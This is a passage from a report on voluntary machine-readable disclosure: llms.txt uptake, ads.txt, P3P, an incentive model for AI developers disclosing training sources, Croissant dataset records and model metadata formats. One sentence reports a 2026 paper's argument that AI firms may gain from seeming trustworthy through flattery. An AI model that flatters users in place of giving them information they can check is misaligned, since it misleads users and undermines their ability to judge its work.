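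Excluding the files from Wix would lower the adoption rate in Common Crawl's sample from 11.7 to about 7 percent, and excluding all templated files would lower it to about 4 percent. The last figure roughly indicates how many publishers wrote the file themselves. It may miss some who deliberately switched on a plugin's llms.txt feature, and Common Crawl could not detect every template.

AI companies have given publishers little encouragement to adopt llms.txt. In a guide that Google (2026) announced in May, the company tells site owners that they can ignore llms.txt for its search engine, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, and that AI search needs no special Schema.org markup. Gary Illyes of Google had already said that the company did not support llms.txt and had no plans to, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

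Days after the guide came out, however, Google's Chrome team added a check for llms.txt to Lighthouse, its tool for testing websites. Chrome for Developers' *llms.txt* warns that agents may spend more time crawling a site without the file, but Lighthouse marks a missing file as "Not Applicable", not as a failure. Asked about the contradiction, John Mueller of Google said the file was not for search and called it a "temporary crutch" that might help AI coding tools read technical documentation.

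Anthropic has been more supportive, and the Web Almanac says it has taken a lead on the llms.txt format. OpenAI's crawler fetches some of the files, and one site owner logged it returning about every 15 minutes. Still, Linehan found that no major AI platform had committed to reading them.

Traffic data suggest that few do. Of the roughly 38,000 files in Linehan's study, 97 percent received no requests in May 2026. The rest received about 22,000 requests, of which AI companies' crawlers and other AI tools made about 4,300. Tools that study or score llms.txt files made another 2,700. No AI bot requested the file from a site that did not have one, so the bots were not routinely looking for it. Coding agents were among the more frequent readers, as Mueller's remark would suggest, so a software company with online documentation may get some benefit from publishing one.

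Most other publishers can only hope for a reward. Some will evidently adopt a format on that basis, but it has to involve very little effort or risk. An llms.txt file takes little work to write, and Wix or a plugin will generate it for them. The file also reveals nothing new, because it lists pages that are already public. A developer that reveals its sources of training data could lose much more, so the spread of llms.txt is only weak evidence that the hope of a reward would be enough to persuade developers to disclose them.

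Nobody appears to have checked on a large scale whether llms.txt files describe their sites correctly. Common Crawl looked mainly at their form. Half the files had the title, summary and lists of links that the proposal calls for, but 23 percent had no links, so they couldn't guide a reader to any pages. Just over 1 percent showed signs that a chatbot had written them, most often an unfilled placeholder for the company's name.

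The researchers found one kind of false statement. In 32 files, the publisher said that Common Crawl's crawler was not allowed on the site. Common Crawl could check robots.txt for 31 of these sites, and none of them blocked it. One owner had described the robots.txt rules in detail but got them wrong. A mistake like this can last a long time if hardly anyone reads the file.

### Comparing the three

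The declarations with the strongest reward were not the most accurate. ads.txt and P3P both gave publishers a financial reason to take part, but an error in ads.txt could cost a publisher sales, while a false P3P code kept browsers from blocking its cookies. The accuracy figures below measure different things, so they cannot be ranked directly.

| | ads.txt | P3P compact policies | llms.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
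| **Reward** | Continued sales to strict buyers, and protection from counterfeiters | Internet Explorer accepts the site's cookies | None promised; publishers hope to appear in AI answers |
| **Cost** | Low, but forgetting a seller can lose sales | Very low for a copied code; an honest one could get cookies blocked | Almost nothing, especially with a software default |
| **Verification** | Buyers compare the seller with the list | Internet Explorer did not check for errors or false statements | None |
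| **Uptake** | 62% of popular sites with auctioned ads (April 2019) | 48 of the 100 most-visited sites (August 2010) | 11.7% of hosts in a large sample (July 2026) |
| **Accuracy** | All observed sales matched the list for 77% of publishers | At least 34% of policies had errors | Unknown; 50% of files had the full recommended structure |

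## A model of the decision to disclose

Whether a publisher is adding markup, listing its advertising sellers or naming its training sources, it has to weigh what it gains against what it risks. A simple inequality sets out the main considerations. A publisher discloses a field, meaning a single labelled fact such as a price or a licence, if:

```
p·r + s > c + e
```

- p is the chance that an intermediary uses the field
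- r is the publisher's gain if it does
- s is the expected loss from silence, for example because customers assume the worst
- c is the cost of producing the field
- e is the exposure cost, meaning the expected loss from revealing the fact

The inequality is this report's own simplification. It reduces the decision to money over a single year and leaves out habit, professional pride and any belief that openness is right. It also assumes that someone makes a decision, but many site owners made none because their software added markup without their knowledge.

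### A shop and an AI developer

All the figures in these examples are invented. Suppose the kettle shop gets 200,000 visits a year from search, each worth $0.20. If Google showed stars and prices in the shop's listings, visits would rise by 5 percent, adding 10,000 visits worth $2,000. The shop thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Google will show them, so its expected gain is $1,000. The markup contains no new information and nobody thinks worse of a shop with a plain listing, so e and s are both zero. If a web designer charges $600 for the markup, the shop pays for it, with an expected net gain of $400.

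A shop a tenth the size would pay the same $600, because the work hardly depends on traffic, but would expect to gain only $100. It would not add the markup at that cost, but if a plugin cut the cost to $20, it would net $80. Lower costs had a similar effect on eBay. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how sellers reveal quality, describes a study by Lewis which found that sellers posted more photos after switching to professional software that made posting easier.

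Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to publish a list of its training sources. It expects the list to bring in $2,000 of extra sales. Compiling the list costs $5,000. Publishing it also adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a $10 million copyright claim, an expected loss of $50,000. The developer would lose $53,000 on average by publishing, so it will publish only if withholding the list would cost more than that.

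Better software would not help much, because most of the developer's cost of disclosing comes from exposure, which a convenient format does not reduce. If a tool cut the cost of compiling the list from $5,000 to $50, the developer would still disclose only if staying silent cost more than $48,050.

Real claims can be far larger than $10 million. *Who Owns the Knowledge?*, a 2025 review of copyright and generative AI, lists a case in which authors sued the AI company Anthropic over the use of pirated books and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A decisive factor was whether the books came from lawful or pirated sources, the kind of fact a full list of sources would reveal. If disclosure raised the risk of a claim that size by 0.5 percentage points, the expected cost would be $7.5 million. Few developers face claims on that scale. Rights holders can also sue a developer that has published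 nothing, so e should include only the risk that disclosure adds. Still, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that fear of legal risk, especially over copyright, may discourage developers from disclosing their training data.

### Choosing which fields to fill in

A developer can make this calculation separately for each field. The table gives an example for one AI model, again with invented figures.

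| Field | Expected reward (p·r) | Loss from silence (s) | Production cost (c) | Exposure cost (e) | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | $500 | $1,000 | $10 | $0 | Yes |
| High score on a well-known test | $1,000 | $500 | $200 | $0 | Yes |
| Error rates for different groups of people | $100 | $200 | $3,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Whether the training data include copyrighted works | $0 | $500 | $50 | $200 | Yes |
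| List of training sources | $2,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | No |

The developer fills in three of the five fields. A user might think the record is fairly complete, although it omits the two facts most likely to reveal a problem.

The yes-or-no statement about copyright puts little burden on developers, partly because it reveals little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that disclosures of this kind seem to impose little burden but are too vague to be useful to creators. A novelist who learns that a model's training data included some copyrighted works still doesn't know whether her books were among them.

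The error rates raise a different problem because the developer must run tests to measure them. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that a duty to publish can discourage research. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. A developer that expects bad results could likewise skip the tests and truthfully say it has no results.

The risk of exposure also depends on what the developer did. A developer that trained its model only on openly licensed datasets could name them at almost no risk, and might win customers by doing so. If disclosure is voluntary, the published lists will therefore tend to come from the developers that risk the least by publishing them.

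### False and empty records

A developer that doesn't want to reveal its sources can also publish a false list. This pays better than silence if:

```
p·r + s > f + q·L
```

Here f is the cost of making up the record, q is the chance that someone exposes it, and L is the developer's loss if that happens. The false record earns the same reward as an honest one and avoids the same suspicion, but the developer faces the expected penalty for lying instead of the exposure cost.

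Suppose that silence would cost the developer $10,000 in lost customers. A false list costs $100 to write and has a 0.1 percent chance of leading to a $1 million loss. The developer's options are then:

- **Honest list:** it loses $53,000
- **Silence:** it loses $10,000
- **False list:** it gains $900

Silence becomes better than lying only if the chance of getting caught rises above 1.19 percent. If customers became much more suspicious and silence cost $60,000, an honest list would be better than silence, but lying would still be the most profitable choice unless the chance of getting caught were above 5.49 percent. Pressuring silent developers without checking what they publish could therefore produce more false records than honest ones.

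A developer can gain even more from an uninformative record than from a false one. The developer could fill in the field with "publicly available data from the internet", which may be true and so carries no penalty for lying. If the platform checks only that the field contains text, the developer gets the full reward.

P3P showed that publishers will make false declarations when software rewards them and nobody checks. A third-party seal doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dranove and Jin cite research by Edelman, who found that websites with a TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman blamed TRUSTe for granting seals without checking applicants thoroughly.

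### The theory that silence gives sellers away

Two economists argued in 1981 that sellers would disclose even without an intermediary to reward them, because buyers would be suspicious of any seller who stayed silent.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box could hold up to 100 apples and know that the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie but can leave the label vague or blank. If the label says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the label is blank, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing from vagueness and may as well state the true number.

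This works even if there is only one seller and buyers have never dealt with it before. Buyers only need to recognize that a seller with something good to report would have little reason to keep quiet.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide any of several pieces of information about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

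In terms of the inequality, p·r, c and e are all zero, so even a small loss from silence is enough to make the seller disclose. But the theory has demanding conditions:

- The seller knows the facts, and buyers know this.
- Stating the facts costs nothing.
- The seller cannot lie, or buyers can easily check the claim after the sale.
- Buyers notice missing information and assume the worst.

A model's licence and file size come close to meeting these conditions, but its training sources don't, because revealing them can be expensive and a customer can't easily check that a list is complete.

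Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only some of the facts, and found that the salesman then reports the most favourable ones. If a customer looks at only five test scores, a developer that ran fifty tests could therefore report the best five. A sceptical customer would assume that the other 45 scores were no better than the worst of those five, but would need to know that the developer had run all fifty tests.

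Grossman suggested using warranties when facts are too expensive to communicate or verify. A car buyer can't easily judge how well a manufacturer built the engine but can tell when it breaks down, and a full warranty makes the engine's quality matter much less to the buyer. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay its customers' legal costs if a copyright owner sued them. This might reassure customers without revealing any sources, but it would not tell authors whether the developer had used their work.

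### How costs stop the process

Economists use the term unravelling for the process in which one seller after another decides to disclose. Suppose five developers offer models that are alike except for the quality of their training data. Fully informed customers would pay $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100 a month for them. If all five stay silent, customers can't tell the models apart and pay the average, $60. The developer of the $100 model discloses to get its full price. The average of the other four is now $50, so the developer of the $80 model discloses too. This continues until only the developer of the worst model is silent, and customers then know that its model is the worst.

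Now suppose disclosure costs each developer the equivalent of $25 a month per customer. The developer of the $100 model still discloses, because it keeps $75 instead of $60. The developer of the $80 model then discloses too, because it keeps $55 instead of $50. But the developer of the $60 model would keep only $35, less than the $40 average for the three remaining models, so it does not disclose and the process stops. Dranove and Jin credit Grossman and Hart, and separately Jovanovic, with showing that only sellers above a certain quality disclose when disclosure is costly.

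Costs also make silence harder to interpret. Customers can't tell whether a silent developer has a $20 model or a $60 one. Interpreting silence is even harder if exposure costs differ between developers and outsiders don't know them. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) analyses this situation, defining cost broadly to include lawsuits and harm from competitors. In the paper's model, a company may be silent because it has bad news or because its disclosure cost is unusually high, and investors can't tell which.

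Companies with low disclosure costs may still publish bad news. When Bertomeu and colleagues applied their model to earnings forecasts by company managers, they found many forecasts that were worse than expected. Standard models in which every company faces the same cost would rule these out. Bertomeu and colleagues also show that full disclosure remains possible as long as no company's cost exceeds the value of what it would reveal. The five developers don't meet this condition, because the one with the $20 model would have to spend $25.

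### Markets where sellers stayed silent

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic theory. The right-hand column gives a reason to doubt each one for training data.

| Assumption | Why it may fail for AI training data |
|---|---|
| Quality has one clear dimension | Customers also care about accuracy, speed and price |
| Sellers know their own quality, and buyers do not | A developer that copied much of the web may not know everything in its data |
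| Disclosure is free | A list of sources can lead to lawsuits |
| Sellers do not react strategically to one another | Large developers compete closely and may learn from each other's lists |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality | Many users may not pay more for better-documented data |
| Buyers all want the same thing | A hospital and a hobbyist may care about different facts |
| Buyers judge silent sellers correctly | Many people may be too trusting |
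| Buyers know how quality varies across the market | Outsiders know little about undisclosed datasets |

Salad dressing seems a much easier case, since fat content is simple to measure and a label costs little. Yet Mathios found that many makers of higher-fat dressings left fat content off the label until US law required it. The unlabeled dressings varied widely in fat content, so buyers could not tell which were fattiest from the missing figure alone. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly after labeling became mandatory, which suggests that at least some buyers had not realized how much fat they contained.

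Competition does not always increase disclosure either. Only about half of US health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, voluntarily published quality data through a national certifier. Some gave the certifier their data but told it not to publish them, so the cost of producing the information can't have been the main reason for withholding it. Jin found that disclosure was on average less common in highly competitive markets, and concluded that insurers were probably using it to set themselves apart from their rivals.

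Sellers may also stay silent to protect their whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to discuss long-term harm even if some brands were less harmful. A developer with slightly better data practices than its competitors might not disclose them if a detailed account would mainly draw attention to how the whole industry collects data.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the theory directly to AI and reaches a pessimistic conclusion. It argues that when users can choose among many similar products, AI firms can gain more from seeming trustworthy, including through flattery, than from providing information that users can verify. The argument is about information that helps users check an AI system's work, but developers may face a similar temptation with model cards.

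### Testing whether people suspect silence

Evidence from real markets can't easily show whether sellers stay silent because buyers are trusting or for other reasons. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the role of trust in an experimental game. Senders had private information, and receivers had to act on whatever the senders chose to reveal.

In a simple disclosure game, a sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and decides whether to show it to a receiver, who then guesses the number. The sender earns more if the guess is high, and the receiver earns more if it is accurate. In theory, the receiver should guess 1 whenever the sender shows nothing, so the sender should reveal every number above 1. But if receivers tend to guess 2.5 when shown nothing, a sender with a 2 earns more by hiding it.

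In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so withholding bad news was often a sensible response to trusting receivers.

AI customers get more feedback about some undisclosed facts than others. A company that tries many models may learn that those without published speed figures tend to be slow. It is much less likely to find out where a model's training data came from, because a model can learn the same things from a pirated book as from a purchased copy. Customers may therefore become suspicious of missing performance figures long before they become suspicious of missing information about data sources. But professional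 buyers have more at stake than players in an experiment, and may ask about sources before they sign a contract.

Even when information is public, few people may act on it. Dranove and Jin report that published ratings led only 0.7 percent of retired US government employees to change their health plans, although the information was worth about $160 a year to each person whose choice it affected. Suppose the AI developer has 2,000 customers, each worth $1,000 a year. If 0.7 percent of them left because of its silence, it would lose $14,000, about a quarter of the $53,000 needed to make disclosure worthwhile. More than 2.65 percent would have to leave to reach that threshold. This is possible, since changing AI models may be easier than changing health insurance.

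An article on VoxEU, an economic policy site, argues that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". For AI, this could mean showing "training sources not disclosed" beside a model's name instead of leaving a blank that few people would notice.

### Publishers and consumers waiting for each other

Even disclosure that would benefit everyone may not happen if publishers are waiting for someone to use their data and intermediaries are waiting for data to use.

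Suppose 10,000 developers have trained models only on openly licensed datasets, so they could name their sources without risk. Filling in the training-data field would cost each developer $40. It would bring each of them $100 of business if a hosting platform let users filter models by that field. The filter would cost the platform $50,000 to build and earn it $10 for every model with the field filled in.

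If all the developers fill in the field, the platform builds the filter and earns $100,000, and each developer gains $60. If none of them do, the platform has no reason to build it, and a developer that filled in the field alone would lose $40. Either situation can last indefinitely. A developer will go first only if it thinks the chance that the platform will build the filter is more than 40 percent, and the platform will build it only if it expects more than 5,000 developers to take part.

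Milgrom described a similar stalemate in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. He considered this unnatural because a buyer who received precise information would surely use it. That is reasonable in a shop, where the buyer only has to listen. A platform has to pay for software before it can use a new field, so it may well ignore good data if there isn't much of it.

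The level of suspicion can persist in the same way. In the earlier example, the developer of the $60 model stayed silent because customers paid $40 for an undisclosed model, more than the $35 it would have kept after disclosing. But if customers had expected that developer to disclose, they would have assumed that any silent developer had a $20 or $40 model and paid only $30. Disclosure would then have been the better choice, even with the same costs and models.

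Bertomeu and colleagues also find that several outcomes are often possible at the same cost. They argue that the one with the least disclosure is the most plausible, because companies can credibly ask investors to interpret silence more generously. The companies that would benefit from this interpretation would stay silent, and their presence among the silent companies would make it accurate. If this applies to AI, customers' suspicion may not be enough to move the market away from widespread silence.

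An intermediary can end publishers' wait by committing first to use their data. The search engines already used markup to produce rich snippets when they launched Schema.org, and many publishers added ads.txt files after Google said it would use them. Software can also supply the data before anyone has promised to use them, although llms.txt shows that the data may then go unused.

Neither approach solves the problem for the developer with $50,000 of exposure. If its $2,000 expected reward assumed a 50 percent chance that a platform would use the list, a firm promise to use it would double the reward to $4,000. The developer would still publish only if staying silent cost it more than $51,000.

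## Croissant and other machine-readable formats for AI datasets and models

Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets, extends Schema.org, so it is the closest existing test of whether the Schema.org approach can work for AI. *Croissant* (Benjelloun and Mattson, 2024) introduced the format in March 2024 as a project of MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Dataset publishers and hosting platforms could easily have waited for each other to adopt it. They didn't because people from Google, Hugging Face and the data-science site Kaggle helped design it, and the platforms then generated the records themselves. Hundreds of thousands of datasets now have Croissant records, but few seem to cover bias, consent or how the data was collected.

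### What a Croissant record contains

A machine-learning dataset might consist of a folder of images and a spreadsheet of labels, and the next one might use a completely different layout. Researchers lose a lot of time working out how each one fits together. Croissant leaves the files as they are and adds a description in JSON-LD, the format most Schema.org markup uses. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, divide the description into four layers:

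- **Dataset metadata:** general facts such as the name and licence, mostly in Schema.org's own terms
- **Resources:** the files that make up the dataset
- **Structure:** how the contents of those files form records, such as the rows and columns of a table
- **Semantics:** what the contents mean for machine learning, such as which column holds the answer a model should learn to predict

Suppose the kettle shop releases its 212 customer reviews as a dataset. A shortened record could look like this:

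```
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "kettle-reviews",
  "description": "212 customer reviews of a steel kettle",
  "license": "cc-by-4.0",
  "distribution": [{
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "reviews.csv",
    "contentUrl": "reviews.csv",
    "encodingFormat": "text/csv"
  }],
  "recordSet": [{
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
    "@id": "reviews",
    "field": [{
      "@type": "cr:Field",
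      "@id": "reviews/stars",
      "dataType": ["sc:Integer", "cr:Label"],
      "source": {
        "fileObject": { "@id": "reviews.csv" },
        "extract": { "column": "stars" }
      }
    }]
  }],
  "rai:dataBiases": "Unhappy customers were more likely to write a review."
}
```

The prefix sc marks terms from Schema.org, cr marks Croissant's own terms, and rai marks those from an extension for responsible AI. The "distribution" block lists the file. The "recordSet" block identifies a column of whole numbers called "stars", and cr:Label marks it as the value to predict.

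A loading program can use this record to download the file and pass each star rating to a model as a number. If the record gives the wrong column name, loading fails and someone will probably notice. The record can also include a checksum, a code calculated from the file's contents, so the program can detect whether the file has changed. Ordinary Schema.org markup isn't tested this way, which may help explain why so many sites label other things as datasets.

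The example file would load just as well if its last line, the statement about bias, were false or missing. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a name, description, licence, web address, creator, publication date and list of files, plus a few technical lines. It does not require any of the responsible-AI fields.

### Who reads and writes the records

Croissant had several uses from the start. Google Dataset Search lets users filter for datasets with Croissant records. TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, the main software frameworks for training models, can load data through the format. Hugging Face, Kaggle and the research platform OpenML publish Croissant records for the datasets they host.

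Akhtar and colleagues reported that these three platforms described more than 400,000 datasets in Croissant. By February 2026 the total had reached 700,000, according to MLCommons (2026). Neither figure comes with a breakdown by platform. Hugging Face had more than 500,000 public datasets that spring, so it could account for over 70 percent of the total if all of them had Croissant records. But it generates records only for certain file formats, so its share is uncertain.

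There is also no exact count of automatically generated records, but they must be the great majority. All the datasets in the 2024 total were on platforms that generate records by default. Writing a record by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes, so writing 700,000 would take 175,000 to 350,000 hours. Hugging Face users created more than 32,000 datasets a month in 2025, so the total can keep growing even if no publisher chooses Croissant.

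This took the platforms little work. They already had Schema.org metadata for their datasets, and several converted uploads to a standard file type, so they mainly had to add fields. CKAN, an open-source program for running data portals, can now also produce Croissant records through an extension. According to CKAN, one of Croissant's authors at Google demonstrated how the format could fit into an extension that already handled Schema.org. As with Yoast's plugin, one change to a shared program can reach every site that runs it.

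Automatically generated records still contain mistakes. Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) found in *Croissant Baker* that platforms had sometimes labelled identification numbers as text or left the structure blank for medical waveforms such as heart recordings. Their program generates records on the user's computer, so hospitals that cannot upload patient data can use it. They tested it on 25 datasets submitted to a 2025 conference, and it produced valid records for 24. In the columns they could match with the submitted records, the data type was the same 97.9 percent of the time. Many of the submitted records probably came from platforms too, so the test partly measures whether two programs produce the same result. Even so, it shows that software can describe most of a dataset's structure.

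The program copies descriptions of a dataset's biases and intended uses into the record if the user supplies them, but does not infer them itself.

### The responsible-AI fields

Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, designed the extension that provides these fields. They drew on datasheets and similar documents, which they considered too dependent on prose for software to process. The main version has 20 fields, covering:

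- **Collection and processing:** how and when people gathered the data, what is missing, and how they cleaned it
- **Labelling:** who labelled the data, on which platform, and how many labels each item received
- **Bias and use:** known biases, limitations, suitable uses and possible effects on society
- **Privacy and upkeep:** personal or sensitive information, and plans for maintaining the dataset

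Version 1.1 of Croissant, released in January 2026, also lets publishers record a dataset's provenance by linking it to its sources, the steps that produced it, and the people or software responsible for each step. MLCommons says that Common Crawl, whose web archive is often used for training data, has adopted this version. An auditor could follow these links from one dataset to the next, but only as far back as publishers have chosen to provide them.

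No one seems to have published how many of the 700,000 records use the responsible-AI fields. The share is probably small, because the platforms do not generate those fields. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which described the fields' use in its 2025 dataset submissions as "minimal" but gave no percentage.

Researchers often disclose the same facts in their papers. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz et al., 2026) examined 602 dataset papers, mostly for popular Hugging Face datasets, and checked whether each contained the information for 30 Croissant fields. The average paper had enough for 19. More than 90 percent discussed the dataset's limitations and suitable uses, but fewer than 25 percent said when the data were collected or explained what was missing. An AI model made these judgements for 500 of the papers without human review. In the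 102 papers that people checked, 36 percent of the responsible-AI fields had no answer, compared with 12 percent of the core fields.

This suggests that fear of exposure was not the main reason researchers left the limitations field empty. Anyone who describes a dataset's flaws in a paper has already made them public, and copying them into a record exposes very little more. But the copying still took work, and the researchers had little to gain from it. A small reward or better software might be enough to get the field filled in for academic datasets. Companies that have never published their sources face a much harder decision.

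### The NeurIPS requirement

The chance to publish at NeurIPS, a prestigious conference, gave academic researchers a strong incentive to use Croissant. In 2025 the conference's datasets and benchmarks track began requiring a Croissant record with every dataset. Authors had to fill in only the core fields and could leave out the responsible-AI extension.

Most accepted papers complied, but the first submissions had gaps. The licence was missing in 11.9 percent, the description in 4.9 percent, the web address in 3.5 percent and the name in less than 1 percent. Uploads routinely get a name and web address, but someone has to choose a licence.

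There is no comparable figure for 2024. Croissant was only a few months old then, and authors who used Hugging Face or Kaggle may have had a Croissant record without knowing it. In 2025, more than 80 percent of accepted papers used Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML or Dataverse, which generate the records automatically. For many authors, complying with the rule therefore meant little more than downloading and submitting a file.

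The rule does not seem to have driven many authors away. Submissions rose from 1,820 to 1,995, although they had been doubling every year before 2024. In a survey answered by 851 authors, 82 percent said hosting had gone smoothly and 16 percent reported difficulties, often with very large datasets. Sixty-three percent thought the hosting and metadata rules raised quality, but authors who disliked the rules may have been less likely to submit or to answer.

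After the poor uptake of the responsible-AI fields, the track's organisers made some of them compulsory. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) argued in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that standard information about a dataset's origins and limits would reduce misuse and misleading conclusions. They offered authors an online editor for the fields and a program that checks the finished file.

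What appears to be an earlier version of the NeurIPS guidelines told authors to complete all 20 fields where relevant. The final list is shorter:

| Field | What authors must provide | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps, quality problems and uses the authors advise against | Text |
| Biases | Known or suspected biases, and groups with too much or too little data | Text |
| Sensitive information | Personal details such as age, health or political beliefs | Text |
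| Use cases | What the data should measure, and evidence that it does | Text |
| Social impact | Possible benefits and harms, and steps to reduce the harms | Text |
| Synthetic data | Whether the dataset contains any | Yes or no |
| Source datasets | The datasets from which this one derives | Links |
| Provenance | How people or software collected, cleaned and labelled the data | Description of each step |

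Only five of the original 20 fields remain, although the provenance field now covers several others. Of the eight fields, the source-datasets field comes closest to a training-data disclosure. However, the rule applies only to researchers who present a dataset as part of their contribution, so a company can keep its training data private by not submitting it.

NeurIPS warns that it may reject a paper if the answers are missing. It also lets authors refer to a section of the paper when something, such as an equation, can't be fully expressed in Croissant. An author who overuses this exception could submit a record full of entries like "see Appendix B", which a search filter can't use.

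Reviewers have to confirm that the answers are present, but it is less clear how well they can judge whether the answers are true. In 2025, 11 percent of the 155 reviewers who answered the survey relied on the paper and had not inspected the dataset directly. An author who falsely writes "no known biases" might not be caught. But lying to reviewers is riskier than sending a false P3P code, because reviewers are machine learning experts and an author's reputation depends partly on their trust.

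NeurIPS does not appear to have published compliance figures for 2026. Even a high rate would mainly show that authors fill in the fields when their paper depends on it, and would be weak evidence of what they do when nobody requires it.

### Formats for AI models

Schema.org still appears to have no dedicated type for AI models, although its releases up to version 30.1, in September 2026, added types for operating systems, conferences and digital product passports. A publisher can describe a model as a SoftwareApplication or a CreativeWork, but neither has a field for training data. *Ensuring FAIRness in Machine Learning Projects* (Efeoğlu, Chen and Schimmler, 2024) criticised Schema.org for covering datasets and software without guidance specific to machine learning.

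Several other formats cover models:

| Format | Required fields | Optional fields for training and limits | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face header | None | Training datasets, original model, test results | Hugging Face's filters and model pages |
| FAIR4ML | None marked as mandatory | Training datasets, intended use, risks | Research catalogues |
| SPDX AI profile | Identifying details, such as supplier and version | Training information, limitations, safety risk | Tools for managing software inventories |
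| CycloneDX | Type and name | Datasets, use cases, technical limitations, fairness | Tools for managing software inventories |

None of the four makes developers disclose training data or known failures.

#### Hugging Face's header

The machine-readable format developers are most likely to encounter is the header at the top of a Hugging Face model card. The site uses the header's fields in its filters and rankings. It can also work out some facts, such as a model's size, from the uploaded files.

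Developers can upload a model without filling in the header, and they fill in some fields far more often than others. The header has no standard field for intended use or known failures, which go in the text below it. *MRM3* (Čop, Bertalanič et al., 2025) proposes a more structured format that also covers energy use and carbon emissions. The paper demonstrates the format with 22 models for locating wireless devices, which shows that it works but not that developers would use it.

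#### FAIR4ML

FAIR4ML is the most direct equivalent of Croissant for models. A task force of the Research Data Alliance, which promotes data sharing among researchers, developed it as an extension of Schema.org. The draft *FAIR4ML Metadata Schema* (Castro, Garijo and colleagues, 2024) adds a type called MLModel with 13 new properties. Four of them link to the datasets used for training, validation, testing and later evaluation. Another links an adapted model to the original. Others cover intended use, risks, carbon emissions, and ethical and legal considerations.

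A model's training-data link can point to a Croissant record, which can point to the dataset's own sources. If every publisher filled in these links, a program could trace a model back to its raw data. A single private dataset, or an entry as vague as "publicly available text", would stop the trace.

The draft asks for risks and biases "in a human-readable manner", so it makes them easy to find but leaves them as prose. FAIR4ML is also at an early stage. The task force released version 0.1.0 in October 2024, and a talk announced by ZB MED, a German life-sciences information centre, presented two early adopters. No large platform generates FAIR4ML records or rewards developers for them, and both kinds of support helped Schema.org spread.

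SEMIC's *MLDCAT-AP* (2026), a more official European format, extends a standard for public data catalogues to cover machine-learning models. Its fields include references to the EU's AI Act. OpenML helped develop the format, which became a candidate recommendation in May 2026.

#### SPDX and CycloneDX

SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for software bills of materials, which are lists of a program's components. Companies use these lists to check the components' licences and to find out quickly whether any of them has a newly discovered security flaw. The Linux Foundation hosts SPDX, and the security nonprofit OWASP runs CycloneDX.

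CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023. Its entry for a model can contain a model card, with sections for the training method, datasets, performance, intended users, technical limitations and risks to particular groups. A valid entry needs only the component's type and name, so a company can list a model without including the card.

SPDX 3.0 followed in 2024 with separate profiles for AI and datasets. The AI profile requires basic identifying details, such as the supplier, version and download location. Information about training, limitations and safety risk is optional. For some sensitive questions, such as whether a developer used personal information in training, SPDX offers the answers "yes", "no" and "no assertion". A customer's software can therefore detect when a developer has declined to answer, and could flag the model for review.

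These formats have a different kind of audience from Schema.org's. A company often gives its inventory to a customer privately, so the customer can insist on certain fields without the supplier having to publish them. This reduces the supplier's risk from disclosure but doesn't help authors or researchers outside the deal. It also makes adoption hard to measure, because web crawlers can't count privately exchanged documents.

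### Which facts fit into fields

Some facts, such as a licence or a file's checksum, can be recorded as fields without losing information, but others that seem simple turn out to be hard to agree on.

Arda and colleagues measured this by asking at least three people whether the same AI-generated answer for a field matched the paper. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

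| Croissant field | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the dataset receives continuous updates | 0.96 |
| How the creators filled in missing values | 0.93 |
| How they prepared the data | 0.46 |
| How they analysed the labelling | 0.45 |
| Publisher | −0.09 |

The second figure is high mainly because most papers do not discuss missing values, and people easily agree that an answer is absent. Agreement was lowest on "Publisher", even though the answer is only a name. Some people took it to mean the platform that hosts the dataset, and others the conference or the creators' employer. A clearer definition could fix that, but it would help less with data preparation, where the answer may be spread over several sections of a paper and people have to decide how much of it matters.

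Intended use covers both what a publisher permits and which tasks the data or model is suitable for. Permissions can often be encoded. Croissant 1.1 supports standard tags for categories such as "Non-Commercial Use", which software can compare with a user's plans. Suitability is much harder to encode because it is a judgement that depends on the circumstances. For example, a model might read chest X-rays well at the hospital that supplied its training data but poorly on images from older machines. If the field contained only "medical imaging", a search would return the model to users with older machines without the warning they need. Including the full warning would preserve the meaning, but two developers would word it differently and a simple filter could not match them.

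Descriptions of known failures can be made machine-readable if everyone uses the same test. For example, "misses 18 percent of tumours in images from older machines" could become a score, a test name and a group of images. That would allow fair comparisons between models, but only for failures that someone had thought to test. Unexpected failures usually first appear in a user's description of something odd.

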